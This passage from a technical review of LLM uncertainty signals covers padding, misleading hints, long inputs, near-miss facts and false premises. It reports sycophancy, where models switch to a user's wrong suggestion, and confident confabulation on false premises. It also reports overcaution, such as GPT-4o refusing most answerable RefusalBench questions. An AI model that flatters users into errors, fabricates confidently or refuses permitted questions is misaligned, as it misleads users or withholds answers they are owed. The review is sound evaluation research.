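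To separate these effects, the evaluator can ask questions whose answers have a fixed form, such as a year, and pad each question to 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. The sentence containing the evidence goes at the start, in the middle or at the end, and the filler is either neutral or similar to the evidence. This gives 18 padded versions and one unpadded version of each question. Because these 19 versions share a question, a confidence interval should treat them as one group rather than as independent observations.

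*Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) uses a similar design on a smaller scale, with a model that classifies text instead of writing answers. The experimenters put up to 800 tokens of distracting text before, around or after the evidence. With 800 tokens of boilerplate, accuracy was 62% when the evidence came first, 42% when it was in the middle and 51% when it came last. The kind of text also mattered. Averaged over positions, accuracy was 57% with 800 tokens of encyclopedia sentences and 42% with text from the model's other tasks. However, *Reasoning on Multiple Needles In A Haystack* (2025) reports no effect from moving the first piece of evidence through a 10,000-token input.

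It is hard to make an input longer without adding anything else that might affect the model. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested masked filler, which takes up space in the input but which the model can't attend to. Performance still dropped by at least 7.9% at 30,000 masked tokens in both models tested, and the researchers concluded that length by itself hurts performance.

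*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reproduces the drop but disputes the explanation. On a retrieval task with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, accuracy was between 0.96 and 0.99 when the filler was visible to the model and between 0.48 and 0.54 when the same filler was masked. Masking leaves long gaps between positions, which do not occur in training. Visible filler can also lower accuracy. Adding 4,096 tokens of blank space cut a small Qwen model's accuracy on the MMLU exam from 59.1% to 36.0%, although 2,048 tokens had no such effect. Visible, unrelated prose is probably the best default for padding, and testing a second kind of filler would show whether the result depends on the filler used.

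### Confident errors from false passages

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, ran an experiment similar to the four-version design, but with whole passages instead of one-line hints. They took questions and supporting passages from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and had GPT-4.1 mini write plausible but false passages. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the false one. The researchers counted a question as mostly correct if at least 10 of the 15 answers were right, and as mostly wrong if at most five were.

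Correct passages moved most questions towards 15 right answers out of 15, and false passages moved many towards none. To see what happened to uncertainty, the researchers picked out the questions that changed category. They measured uncertainty from the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. If a₁ to a_K are the K highest logits for a token, then

uncertainty = K ÷ Σ (aₖ + 1)

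so higher logits mean lower uncertainty. For each answer they averaged the lowest token scores, which come from the part where the model was most certain.

When a correct passage turned wrong answers into right ones, this uncertainty fell, as it should. When a false passage turned right answers into wrong ones, the scores became more tightly concentrated instead of rising as they should have. For Qwen 2.5 (7B) and Gemma 3 (12B), the scores also shifted downwards, so the wrong answers looked more certain than the earlier right ones.

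The finding matters for systems that answer from retrieved documents, but it is weaker evidence about hints in general. The models were instructed to answer strictly from the supplied sources, so a model that repeated a false passage was following its instructions and could reasonably be certain about what the passage said. To test misleading hints, researchers should instruct models to give the true answer, or compare results under both instructions. The main experiment also had no irrelevant passage for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the change came simply from having text to read.

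The uncertainty measure is also a problem because it depends on the size of the logits as well as the differences between them. Logits of 20 and 18 give an uncertainty of 2 ÷ (21 + 19) = 0.050. Logits of 30 and 28 give 2 ÷ (31 + 29) = 0.033, although the two tokens' relative probabilities are the same. A passage that raised all the logits would therefore make the model seem more certain. Gemma showed the most extreme shift. In a separate test without passages, a signal built from these logit measures ranked Gemma's TriviaQA answers much worse than average log-probability did (AUROC 0.611 against 0.806). The experiment would be more convincing if it showed the same shift in sequence probability.

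Zhou and colleagues propose probes as a remedy. On TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, their best probe for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.794, against 0.591 for average log-probability. On TriviaQA the gap was smaller, at 0.812 against 0.774. But these tests had no misleading passages, so they don't show that a probe would catch the errors such passages cause.

Another option is to use the model's answers to the plain question as part of the signal. *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models* (2025) compares answers given with and without supporting text and measures how consistent they are when pooled. Suppose a model answers "1969" five times without a hint and "1971" five times with one. The semantic entropy is 0 in each set but 1 bit in the pooled set, so pooling reveals a change that neither set shows alone.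 But a true hint that corrected five wrong answers would also give 1 bit, so another measure is needed to tell whether the hint improved the answer.

### Typos, chat history and an instruction to sound confident

Bakman and colleagues tested a wider range of signals on milder additions. They define a transformation T as acceptable if T(x) has the same set of right answers as the original question x, and they call a signal robust if it performs about as well on T(x) as on x. They applied three kinds of transformation to 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and GSM8K, using Llama 3 (8B) and GPT-4o-mini:

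- random typing errors, which replaced, swapped, deleted or inserted one or two characters;
- three earlier questions with the model's answers, either from the same dataset or from the other one;
- an instruction to sound confident, which for Llama began "Be confident in your responses. Avoid hesitation or uncertainty."

Typing errors had little effect on the PRR of most signals, even with two errors per question. Chat history did little harm either, except to a signal based on attention. On GSM8K, a history of similar questions improved the probability signals for GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because the earlier answers served as examples. The instruction to sound confident did the most harm, lowering PRR on several combinations of model and dataset, especially for probability signals on GPT-4o-mini. Signals based on agreement among samples were less affected.

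That last result gives some support to the case for sampling. An instruction about tone can change which words a model is likely to use without changing its knowledge, and comparing samples by meaning ignores much of the change in wording. However, the two models received different instructions. GPT-4o-mini's came from an automated search for an effective prompt, so the prompt, rather than the model, may explain the greater damage there.

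The good results for typing errors and chat history also cover only small changes. The questions had one or two wrong characters, far fewer than "wat yr did apolo 11 land on teh moon", and the chat history was only three short exchanges. PRR doesn't change when all scores shift equally, so a test of confidence instructions should set a threshold on the plain questions, apply it to the altered ones, and count how many wrong answers it still catches.

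### When is it reasonable to follow a hint?

A person who is unsure of a date should probably listen to a history teacher, and a model that gives way to a hint isn't always flattering the user. Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far a hint should move anyone's confidence. If R means that the model's original answer is right and H is the hint, then

P(R | H) = P(H | R) × P(R) ÷ [P(H | R) × P(R) + P(H | not R) × (1 − P(R))]

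Suppose the model's answer is 1969 and the teacher says 1971. The teacher would say this with probability 0.05 if 1969 were right and 0.60 if it were wrong. If the model began 80% sure of 1969, its confidence should drop to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.12), or 25%. A model that began 99% sure should drop only to 89% and keep its answer. If the hint came from someone guessing at random, the two likelihoods would be equal and neither model should change its confidence.

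Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, test whether models follow this rule. They ask a model for its prior probability of an outcome and for the probability of a piece of evidence if the outcome does or doesn't occur. From these they calculate what the model's final probability should be, and compare it with the one the model states. They also ask for the final probability with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed third party predicting the outcome, and with the user predicting it. The third-party version accounts for the chance that an opinion is real evidence. Any further shift in probability when the user holds the same opinion counts as sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user.

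They found such extra movement on three tasks: forecasting how conversations end, judging whether actions are moral, and judging whether behaviour is acceptable in a given culture. Sycophancy mostly increased the error in models that already moved too far in response to evidence, but it could accidentally bring models that moved too little closer to the Bayesian answer.

The standard has the same limitation as the coherence tests discussed earlier. A model that stated that users are always right could agree with every user and still follow Bayes' rule. The third-party comparison also assumes that a user knows no more than an unnamed stranger, which is doubtful when the subject is something like the user's own symptoms. The tasks lack simple factual answers, so the results don't show how often a false hint produces a confident factual error.

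Guo, Yan and colleagues come closer to that question in *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026). They measured each model's uncertainty on a ten-option exam question by sampling its answer 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4) and calculating the entropy of its choices. They then offered the model the right option with three wrong ones. After it chose, they suggested a fifth option, also wrong, and recorded whether the model switched. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model switched, averaged over seven models.

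| Exam | Zero entropy at first | Some entropy at first |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0 | 39.6 |
| Medical treatment | 24.5 | 35.1 |
| Economics | 10.1 | 37.6 |
| Business | 16.2 | 29.9 |

Models usually adopted the user's suggestion more often when they had been uncertain. They also did so more often when the suggestion was plausible and when the user seemed to be an expert, which fits the Bayesian account. Guo and colleagues attribute switches at zero entropy to sycophancy learned from training on human preferences, and they call the other switches uncertainty-driven conformity.

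The split is useful but less clean than those names suggest. An option that a model chooses 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 samples and about a 60% chance of not appearing in 50, so some of the answers labeled "certain" were not. The attribution to preference training is also untested, because all seven models had received it. Some of the large differences rest on few questions. Llama 3.3 (70B) switched on 77.2% of uncertain economics questions and 7.0% of certain ones, but its overall rate of 9.9% implies that only about 35 of the 844 questions (4%) were in the uncertain group.

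A model is more likely to change its answer after a hint if its entropy on the plain question is high, so sampling the question without the hint could provide a useful signal. But many switches occur without high entropy. On medical diagnosis, Qwen 2.5 (32B) abandoned 48.9% of its zero-entropy answers, and these made up about three quarters of all its switches.

A wrong answer should be labelled wrong even if the model had a good reason to switch to it, such as a hint from a teacher who happened to be mistaken. But the share of true hints does affect how confident the model should be. If 90% of the hints in a test are true, a model that always follows them should have a confidence of 0.9. The same model with the same confidence would look badly overconfident in a test where every hint is false. Test designers therefore need to state the share of true hints, and calibration figures from tests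 with different shares are not comparable.

### Confidence after thousands of tokens of input

There is much less evidence about long inputs, and most of it concerns accuracy. The most direct study of confidence is *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026), which tested reasoning models on the same problems alone and after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays. The table shows the results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

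| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3% | 57.6% | 10,762 | 3,711 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6% | 78.0% | 11,121 | 7,619 |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 85.1% | 82.1% | 12,364 | 6,939 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 84.1% | 82.6% | 3,638 | 2,047 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 89.6% | 89.6% | 12,927 | 10,922 |

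All five models reasoned for less time, and four became less accurate. They mostly dismissed the extract in a sentence and didn't seem confused by it, but they checked their answers less. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen3 (32B)'s reasoning shrank by about 12% before its first candidate answer and by 36% after it.

To test whether the padding itself was responsible, the researchers took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases with no padding, 26% with 128 tokens of padding and 46% with 16,000. They also cut the reasoning at the same point and asked the model how confident it was in the partial solution. It gave the maximum confidence more often in every condition with added context than in the one without. Because the partial solution was the same each time, neither problem difficulty nor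 reasoning quality can explain the difference.

This is good evidence that irrelevant text can raise stated confidence, which is worrying because accuracy fell at the same time. It doesn't show that stated confidence gets worse at ranking answers, because the padding may have raised confidence equally for right and wrong answers.

The shortened reasoning could more directly undermine another signal, the length of the reasoning trace. *U-Space* (2026) cites work in which this length is a competitive measure of confidence. If longer reasoning is treated as a sign of doubt, a padded question will look easier than its plain version. On olympiad mathematics, Qwen3.5's reasoning fell from 28,771 tokens to 16,415 with the Shakespeare extract, while its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. A length threshold set on plain questions would therefore accept more answers to padded questions, even though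 the model is wrong more often on them.

*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) finds that signals can help a model work with even longer inputs, of 131,000 tokens or more. The system searches for a good program for reading the input, guided by stated confidence, reasoning length and a third signal. The three together improved accuracy more than any of them alone, and the best single signal varied between datasets. These gains suggest that the signals keep some value on very long inputs. But the gains are in the whole system's accuracy, and a signal that helps choose between programs may not help much in deciding which final answers to withhold.

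In *UT-ACA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sees only small retrieved pieces of a long document and has to detect when it needs more. They labelled each output token as correct, an admission of ignorance or a hallucination, and treated the last two as uncertain. The gap between the two highest logits separated certain from uncertain tokens with 55.5% accuracy, close to guessing, while a trained detector reached 83.4%.

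The comparison puts the logit gap at a disadvantage, because a model may write "I don't know" with complete confidence, yet those tokens are counted as uncertain. The training and test data were both artificial biographies, which gives the trained detector an advantage. The full system ran on documents of 171,000 to 400,000 tokens, but the detector's task was to notice missing evidence, which is different from judging an answer when all the evidence is available.

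Zhang, Konomi and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation between question length and the model's confidence in *GreekMMLU*, a large collection of Greek exam questions. But the questions averaged only about 135 tokens, so the result doesn't show what happens at 10,000. The longer questions also came from different subjects, particularly language exams with reading passages, which makes the effect of length hard to isolate. And if accuracy changes with length while confidence stays the same, confidence becomes a less reliable guide to accuracy.

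No published test seems to measure the AUROC of sequence probability, semantic entropy and a probe on the same questions, padded from a few dozen tokens to tens of thousands. Such a test could use existing methods on the matched versions described above. Until someone runs it, good results on short questions are a poor basis for trusting any of these signals on long documents.

### Confidence along a long answer

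More is known about long outputs. Amit and colleagues used their generated tasks to measure calibration at each unit of an answer, such as a matrix entry. The expected calibration error of the average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the beginning of an answer to above 0.5 near the end.

Replacing each score with the observed accuracy of similar scores reversed the pattern, making calibration poor at the start of an answer and much better later. This is probably because models are more accurate early in an answer, so a correction based on average accuracy across all positions makes the early scores too low. Evaluators who report a single calibration error for the whole answer would miss both patterns.

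Part of the decline may come from how the answers are marked. The program compares each answer with the solution position by position. In one task, the model writes the complementary strand of a DNA sequence. If it skips one letter, every later letter sits one place too early and matches by chance only about a quarter of the time, even if the model makes no further mistakes. Its confidence in those letters would then look far too high. The researchers also tried a marking method that realigns the sequences, and it changed the results on some tasks.

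They used the DNA task to separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes. They kept the question fixed, corrupted right letters or corrected wrong ones in what a model had already written, and had it write the next letter again. Corruption lowered the chance that the next letter was right by an average of 0.23, while correction raised it by 0.12. In a statistical model that held earlier correctness constant, longer answers were associated with a further drop of up to 0.43, with 95% of that drop in the first 67 letters. Length was not randomised, so this estimate is less secure than those from the edits. The results suggest that later errors depend partly on earlier ones, and that a signal that scores each claim in isolation ignores useful information.

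Correcting calibration at each position would not solve the problem of ranking right units above wrong ones. When Amit and colleagues compared right and wrong units within a single answer, many models had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.7, so raw confidence was often little better than guessing. Comparing whole lines, such as the rows of a matrix, across different answers gave better results, but some of that improvement may come from telling easy problems from hard ones. A user who wants to find the wrong number in a long table needs the comparison within one answer.

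## Do signals respond to near-miss facts, false premises and nonsense?

The three remaining input classes require the model to reject an almost-true detail, correct a false assumption or decline to answer. Signals that work on ordinary questions can be nearly useless on these inputs, and which ones fail depends on the kind of question.

### Building near-miss pairs

A near-miss pair is a true statement and a copy with one detail changed. The change can be graded by how close the new detail is to the true one.

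| True statement | Obvious error | Moderate error | Subtle error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person on the Moon was Neil Armstrong | Isaac Newton | Yuri Gagarin | Buzz Aldrin |
| Apollo 11 carried 3 astronauts | 300 | 7 | 2 |
| Apollo 11 landed in 1969 | 1869 | 1959 | 1968 |

Negation doesn't come in degrees, but it makes useful pairs, such as "Apollo 13 landed on the Moon" and "Apollo 13 did not land on the Moon". The true version should contain "not" in half of these pairs. Otherwise, a signal could do well just by responding to that word.

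The three grades come from Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*. They first checked which details models most often get wrong, and found high error rates for numbers and dates. Three language models then edited Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions. The edits gave one person or place the attributes of another, changed a number or date, or invented a detail. An obvious edit changed the duo Red Axes from Israeli to Norwegian, while a subtle one changed a record's run from 29 weeks to 28. All three models had to approve each edit, and a manual check of 100 English items found 98% valid.

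The edited English passages had a perplexity of 12.1, against 11.1 for the originals. Either the edits read slightly less naturally, or the model used to measure perplexity had learned some of the facts. When testing sequence probability, researchers need to distinguish these explanations, for example by swapping details between two true statements so that "Armstrong" and "Aldrin" each appear once in a true statement and once in a false one.

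Qiu and colleagues asked 14 models whether passages contained errors. Half of the passages did, and accuracy in English ranged from 54% to 85%. Averaged over the models, recall was 87.5% for obvious errors, 76.7% for moderate ones and 81.6% for subtle ones. Subtle errors may have been easier to catch than moderate ones because the passages contained several edits. One subtle example changes five details and adds an invented magazine citation, and a model needs to notice only one of these edits. Near-miss items for testing uncertainty signals should therefore change only one detail each.

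The evaluator can then count how often the false version gets the higher uncertainty score. This works for sequence probability, probes and P(True), which all score a particular answer. Semantic entropy gives both versions the same score, so it can be tested only on near-misses in answers the model wrote itself.

### When every sample repeats the same error

Semantic entropy misses errors that appear in every sample. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia with probability 0.95, five samples will all name Sydney 77% of the time, and ten samples will all do so 60% of the time.

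Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, looked at questions on which all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is always zero on such questions, so its AUROC is 0.5. They propose replacing probabilities with logits. For a group of answers with the same meaning, drawn from n samples,

energy = −(1 ÷ n) × Σ (mean logit of the tokens in each answer of the group)

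If five answers agree and each has a mean logit of 20, the energy is −20. If each has a mean logit of 15 instead, the energy is −15, which counts as more uncertain.

| Model and questions | Wrong, among unanimous answers | AUROC of semantic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8B), Chinese SimpleQA | 44% | 0.667 |
| Qwen3 (8B), TriviaQA | 25% | 0.621 |
| ERNIE (21B), Chinese SimpleQA | 23% | 0.589 |
| ERNIE (21B), TriviaQA | 14% | 0.658 |

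Unanimous errors are common enough to matter. The case for using logits is weaker, because they were compared only with a signal that can't rank these questions at all. Sequence probability also varies between unanimous answers and might have worked as well. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't directly fix the size of the logits, a problem that also affected the experiment with false passages.

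*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes catch such errors, using the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. On Qwen2 (7B), a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.64 for P(True), 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.52 for token entropy. Across the four models compared, semantic entropy scored 0.55 to 0.60 and the probes 0.80 to 0.94. Answer length alone scored 0.54, so the probes were not just detecting longer answers.

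The experiment's design favours probes, though. They were tested on right and wrong answers that the dataset supplied, not answers the model had written. If semantic entropy was scored against the same labels, it was bound to do badly, because it gives the right and wrong answers to a question the same score. P(True) doesn't have this problem, but its result is unstable, since it scored 0.48 in another comparison in the study with the same model and dataset. On three more ordinary datasets, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95, about as good as a detector based on activations, so activations had an advantage only on misconceptions.

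The probes' performance also depended on their training data. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on the three ordinary datasets. On HaluEval, a set of questions with passages and answers, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, so they mostly ranked wrong answers as safer than right ones. Training on several datasets at once raised the average on the ordinary datasets to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. A probe is a plausible remedy for repeated errors only if its training set contains errors of that kind. It also still needs testing on mistakes the model makes by itself.

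### Questions with no direct answer

False premises and nonsense cover several different problems. Each needs an answerable twin that is as similar as possible.

| Problem | Question | Answerable twin |
|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | What is the capital of Tarvonia? | What is the capital of the Comoros? (Moroni) |
| False premise | Why did Marie Curie refuse her first Nobel Prize? | Why did Marie Curie receive her first Nobel Prize? (For research on radioactivity) |
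| Formal impossibility | What is cot(−540°)? | What is cot(−495°)? (1) |
| Interpretable oddity | The building bounced through the party. Who was it? | Sam came to the party dressed as a building. The building bounced through the party. Who was it? (Sam) |
| Pure nonsense | How many litres of Tuesday does Apollo 11 weigh? | How many astronauts did Apollo 11 carry? (3) |

The Comoros are a better match for an invented country than France is, because if all the real countries are famous, a signal can separate the two groups by familiarity alone. Formal impossibilities count as false premises under the rule given earlier, since one fact corrects them (−540° has no cotangent), but they should have their own label.

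Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, give a good reason to label different kinds of unanswerable question separately. They compared impossible mathematics and code prompts with answerable versions in 11 models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. A single direction in the activations, measured before the model began its answer, separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.94. Models still answered impossible prompts, for example by giving the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined, as 0. When Du and Hu applied directions learned from impossible prompts to false-premise questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.90. A signal that detects one kind of unanswerable question may therefore do little better than chance on another.

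The direction also affected behaviour. Adding it to the activations of Mistral (7B) made the model treat more answerable prompts as invalid, and subtracting it made the model treat fewer impossible ones as invalid. The changes were 33 to 44 percentage points larger than those produced by random directions. Du and Hu conclude that the information is present but doesn't reliably lead the model to abstain.

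Odd sentences are harder to distinguish from nonsense. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (Olsen and Padó, 2026) used 200 sentences from five collections of strange or implausible text. Sixteen people rated how much sense the sentences made, from 1 to 7, first alone and then with a context written by a language model. The average rating rose from about 3.9 to 5.4. "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" went from 1 to 6 when the context described lightning that made the figures in a painting seem to run. No context made sense of "Every eggplant wasn't dropping by every mall."

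The study classes 45.5% of the sentences as purely nonsensical on their own and 24.5% in context. This class evidently covers more than the lowest score, because the ratings without context were spread almost evenly over the scale. The raters agreed poorly (Kendall's τ = 0.16). Two language models gave lower ratings than people did, so a designer who uses a model to sort the items will probably class too many odd but meaningful ones as nonsense. It would be safer to show each item to several people, with and without a helpful context, and keep only those that nobody can make sense of. The "litres of Tuesday" question might fail this test, because somebody could read "Tuesday" as the name of a barrel.

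### A model that answers false premises

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the model that Apple provides to app developers, which has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device. They asked it 110 questions with false premises and 150 answerable ones. They counted a response as a confident confabulation if it gave a substantive answer with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100.

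Apple's model confidently confabulated on 69.1% of the false premises and abstained on the other 30.9%. It refused only 0.7% of the answerable questions. Three open models of similar size confabulated on 7% to 26% of the false premises. Apple's model ran on the device and answered in a structured format, while the others ran on a remote service, so the models alone may not explain the gap. The count also excludes answers with a stated confidence below 80, which affects models differently. Apple's model had an average stated confidence of 98.8 on factual questions, so hardly any of its answers could fall below the cut-off.

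Stated confidence was no better than chance as a signal on factual questions, with an AUROC of 0.47. Fifteen visible features of the output, such as length and hedging, reached only 0.55. Agreement among five samples did far better. On 76 of the false-premise questions, withholding answers when the samples disagreed cut confident confabulation from 75.0% to 2.6%.

The results on repeated errors seem to contradict this because they involve a different kind of error. Common misconceptions appear often in training text, so a model can repeat them word for word. Nothing in the training text fixes the details of something that doesn't exist, so a model may invent different ones each time. Agreement between answers should therefore detect errors better on invented entities than on common misconceptions, and a suite should report the two separately.

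The method behind this improvement also withheld 72% of answers to 103 ordinary trivia questions, and the number of right answers fell from 44 to 24. A filter this strict would block most answers to questions with false premises even if it couldn't recognise those premises. The study doesn't report how the method affected the answerable controls, which would have shown how much of the gain came from recognising false premises.

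### Is the answer wrong, or the question?

The most useful comparison of these problems is *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026), which tests whether one signal can detect both wrong answers and unanswerable questions. Wagner gave five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters up to 300 questions each from SelfAware, half of them answerable. The responses fall into three groups: right answers, wrong answers to answerable questions, and responses to unanswerable questions.

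For every response, Wagner measured answer confidence in two ways, by the average log-probability of the tokens and by the entropy of the first token. A probe used the activations at the end of the question, before the answer. Wagner fitted the same type of logistic regression to both kinds of signal, so that the probe would not outperform the confidence measures merely because it had training labels.

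SelfAware's unanswerable questions tend to be philosophical or speculative and differ in vocabulary from the answerable ones. Wagner therefore also used CREPE, a set of questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which have a false premise. Each model answered 500 questions with false premises and 500 without. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the five models.

| Signal | SelfAware: right or wrong answer | SelfAware: answerable or not | CREPE: sound or false premise |
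|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence, trained | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Probe | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| P(True) | – | 0.62–0.78 | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking "can you answer this?" | – | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the premise is false | – | – | 0.43–0.67 |
| Word counts of the question | – | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Answer confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but hardly separated wrong answers from responses to unanswerable questions. On a standardised scale, its averages for Gemma 2 (2B) were 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. The answerability probe hardly separated right answers from wrong ones but clearly separated both from unanswerable questions, with averages of 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90. Its training labels grouped right and wrong answers together, but they do not fully explain this result.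 When Wagner left all the wrongly answered questions out of the training data, the probe still separated them from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98.

Word counts alone, without any language model, reached 0.87 on SelfAware, so the near-perfect probe results there are less impressive than they look. On CREPE, where the two groups of questions are much more alike, word counts scored 0.59 and the probes 0.69 to 0.73. A simpler detector, based on the difference between average activations, scored 0.74 to 0.78. Probes trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, so part of what they learned carries over. This is a modest advantage over answer confidence.

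The weak results for answer confidence may be partly due to the models' low accuracy on the answerable questions, which was only 28% to 42%. Suppose confidence separates right answers from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.80, but separates wrong answers from unanswerable questions no better than chance. The overall AUROC would then be 0.28 × 0.80 + 0.72 × 0.50, or 0.58, for a model with 28% accuracy, and 0.77 for a model with 90% accuracy. The same signal could therefore look much better on a stronger model. CREPE has no correctness labels, so the size of this effect on its results is unknown.

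Answer confidence may still be useful on SelfAware if the only goal is to withhold bad responses, since both groups of bad responses score lower than right answers. But a user can't tell from the score whether the model lacks the fact or the question needs correcting.

By contrast, answer confidence in Gemma 2 (2B) had an AUROC of 0.90 when Wagner compared questions about invented countries with questions about prominent real ones. The SelfAware probe scored 0.76 on the same questions. Wagner suggests that the model is less confident about names it recognises as fictional. Familiarity could explain the result equally well, because all the real countries were well known. In related tests with obscure real countries, such as Nauru, answer confidence was near chance (0.42 to 0.55). The 0.90 comes from one small model and is no reason to expect answer confidence to detect false premises about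 familiar things.

Wagner also tried telling models to look for false assumptions. Llama 3.1 (8B) answered 120 CREPE questions with false premises and 120 sound ones.

| Instruction | False premises challenged | Sound questions challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 0% | 0% |
| Point out any false assumption | 74% | 57% |
| The same, for a random 35% of questions | 26% | 20% |
| The same, for the 35% the probe found most suspicious | 42% | 14% |

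The general instruction mostly made the model challenge more questions, whether or not their premises were false. If a quarter of questions have false premises, as in CREPE, only about 30% of its challenges would be to questions that have one. Using the probe to choose the questions would raise this to about 50%, but the model would miss more false premises. Qwen2.5 (7B) was even less selective under the general instruction, challenging 76% of false premises and 78% of sound questions.

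### Separate labels and separate scores

An uncertainty score can be used to detect wrong responses or unanswerable questions, and these two uses can conflict. Suppose a model is asked about a leopard's wings and replies, correctly and confidently, that leopards have none. A signal for wrong responses should give this reply a low score because it is correct, while a signal for unanswerable questions should give it a high score because the question has a false premise. If a test uses a single "bad" label for both cases, a signal that does one job well can appear to fail because it doesn't do the other.

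Evaluators therefore need two labels for every item, one for whether the question has a direct answer and one for whether the response was right. They can then compute two AUROCs for each class, one comparing wrong responses with right ones within the class and the other comparing the unanswerable questions with their answerable twins. Sometimes only the second can be computed. For example, Llama challenged none of the false premises under the plain instruction, so that class may have contained no right responses to compare with the wrong ones.

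Separate scores also allow separate limits on each kind of error. Wagner required a system to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the questions it would get wrong, with 90% confidence that both limits held. For Llama 3.1 (8B), a threshold on answer confidence met both limits but kept only 5 of 16 right answers in the final test. Adding a threshold on the probe kept 12. A single score combining the two signals kept 13, so the advantage of separate thresholds is not that they keep more right answers, but that they show which kind of error each threshold controls. With 16 right answers, these differences are only suggestive, and the limits could be certified in only 68 of 100 random splits of the data.

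### How to mark refusals

A simple "refused or answered" label loses too much information. The marks below fit both kinds of question.

| Response | If the question is answerable | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a direct answer | Right or wrong, by the reference | Wrong |
| Declines without a reason | False refusal | Right, but flaw not named |
| Names a flaw in the question correctly | – | Right, flaw named |
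| Names a flaw that isn't there, or corrects it falsely | Wrong | Wrong |

The evaluator should exclude false refusals from the AUROC for right and wrong answers but report how many there were. Otherwise a model could improve its score by refusing every hard question. The last row matters because a challenge can itself be false. Only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises passed an automatic comparison with CREPE's corrections, though some of the others may have been correct but worded differently.

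Wagner's tests with real but little-known countries count any answer as an error, even a true one. That makes sense for a system meant to stay within what it reliably knows, but a test of uncertainty signals should mark a true answer about a country like Nauru as correct.

Searching for refusal phrases is a poor way to mark responses because it can miss those that recognise the problem without refusing. Du and Hu sampled 50 impossible prompts for each combination of model and dataset and found no responses that only refused, although some recognised the problem. A reply such as "the cotangent is undefined here" contains no "I cannot" or "I don't know". Pandey and colleagues match responses against a published list of phrases that covers challenges as well as refusals. This method is easy to reproduce but can miss unexpected wording, so a person or a language model should check the responses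 that match nothing.

Giving half marks for uncertainty can also be misleading. Qiu and colleagues gave an "uncertain" verdict half a point, including on 500 English descriptions of things that don't exist. On these, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.4% and the much smaller Qwen3 (8B) scored 95.9%, although Gemini never accepted an invented description as true and Qwen accepted about 3% of them. Gemini scored lower because it said "uncertain" 93.2% of the time and called the rest false. The set contained no true descriptions, so a model that called everything false would have scored 100%. On the balanced set of real passages, Qwen's accuracy was only 54%.

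Refusals also complicate semantic entropy. If three of five samples decline in different words and the other two invent different answers, the program that groups the samples by meaning should put the three refusals in one group. The entropy is then 1.37 bits. If the program treats each refusal as a separate meaning, the entropy is 2.32 bits, the same as for five different invented answers.

The best controls for over-refusal are questions with a flaw too small to prevent an answer. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that strong models could answer using supporting documents, and introduced six kinds of flaw, including contradictions, missing information and false premises, at three strengths. Questions with the weakest flaws remained answerable, while the other two strengths called for a refusal that named the kind of flaw. On questions with one document,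 GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of those it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones, which a test with only unanswerable questions would not have shown. It identified the kind of flaw in only 54% of the cases where it should have refused.

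## Does a signal add anything to what the question text already shows?

Some questions look hard before any model has answered them, such as sums of six-digit numbers or questions about obscure footballers. A program given only the question can use such clues to predict where a model will go wrong, and an uncertainty signal may do little more than that. According to several studies, much of the reported success of these signals comes from the wording of the questions and answers, from difficulty, or from the mix of easy and hard classes in a test. If so, a developer could sometimes use a word count instead of sampling ten answers.

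### Pooling easy and hard classes

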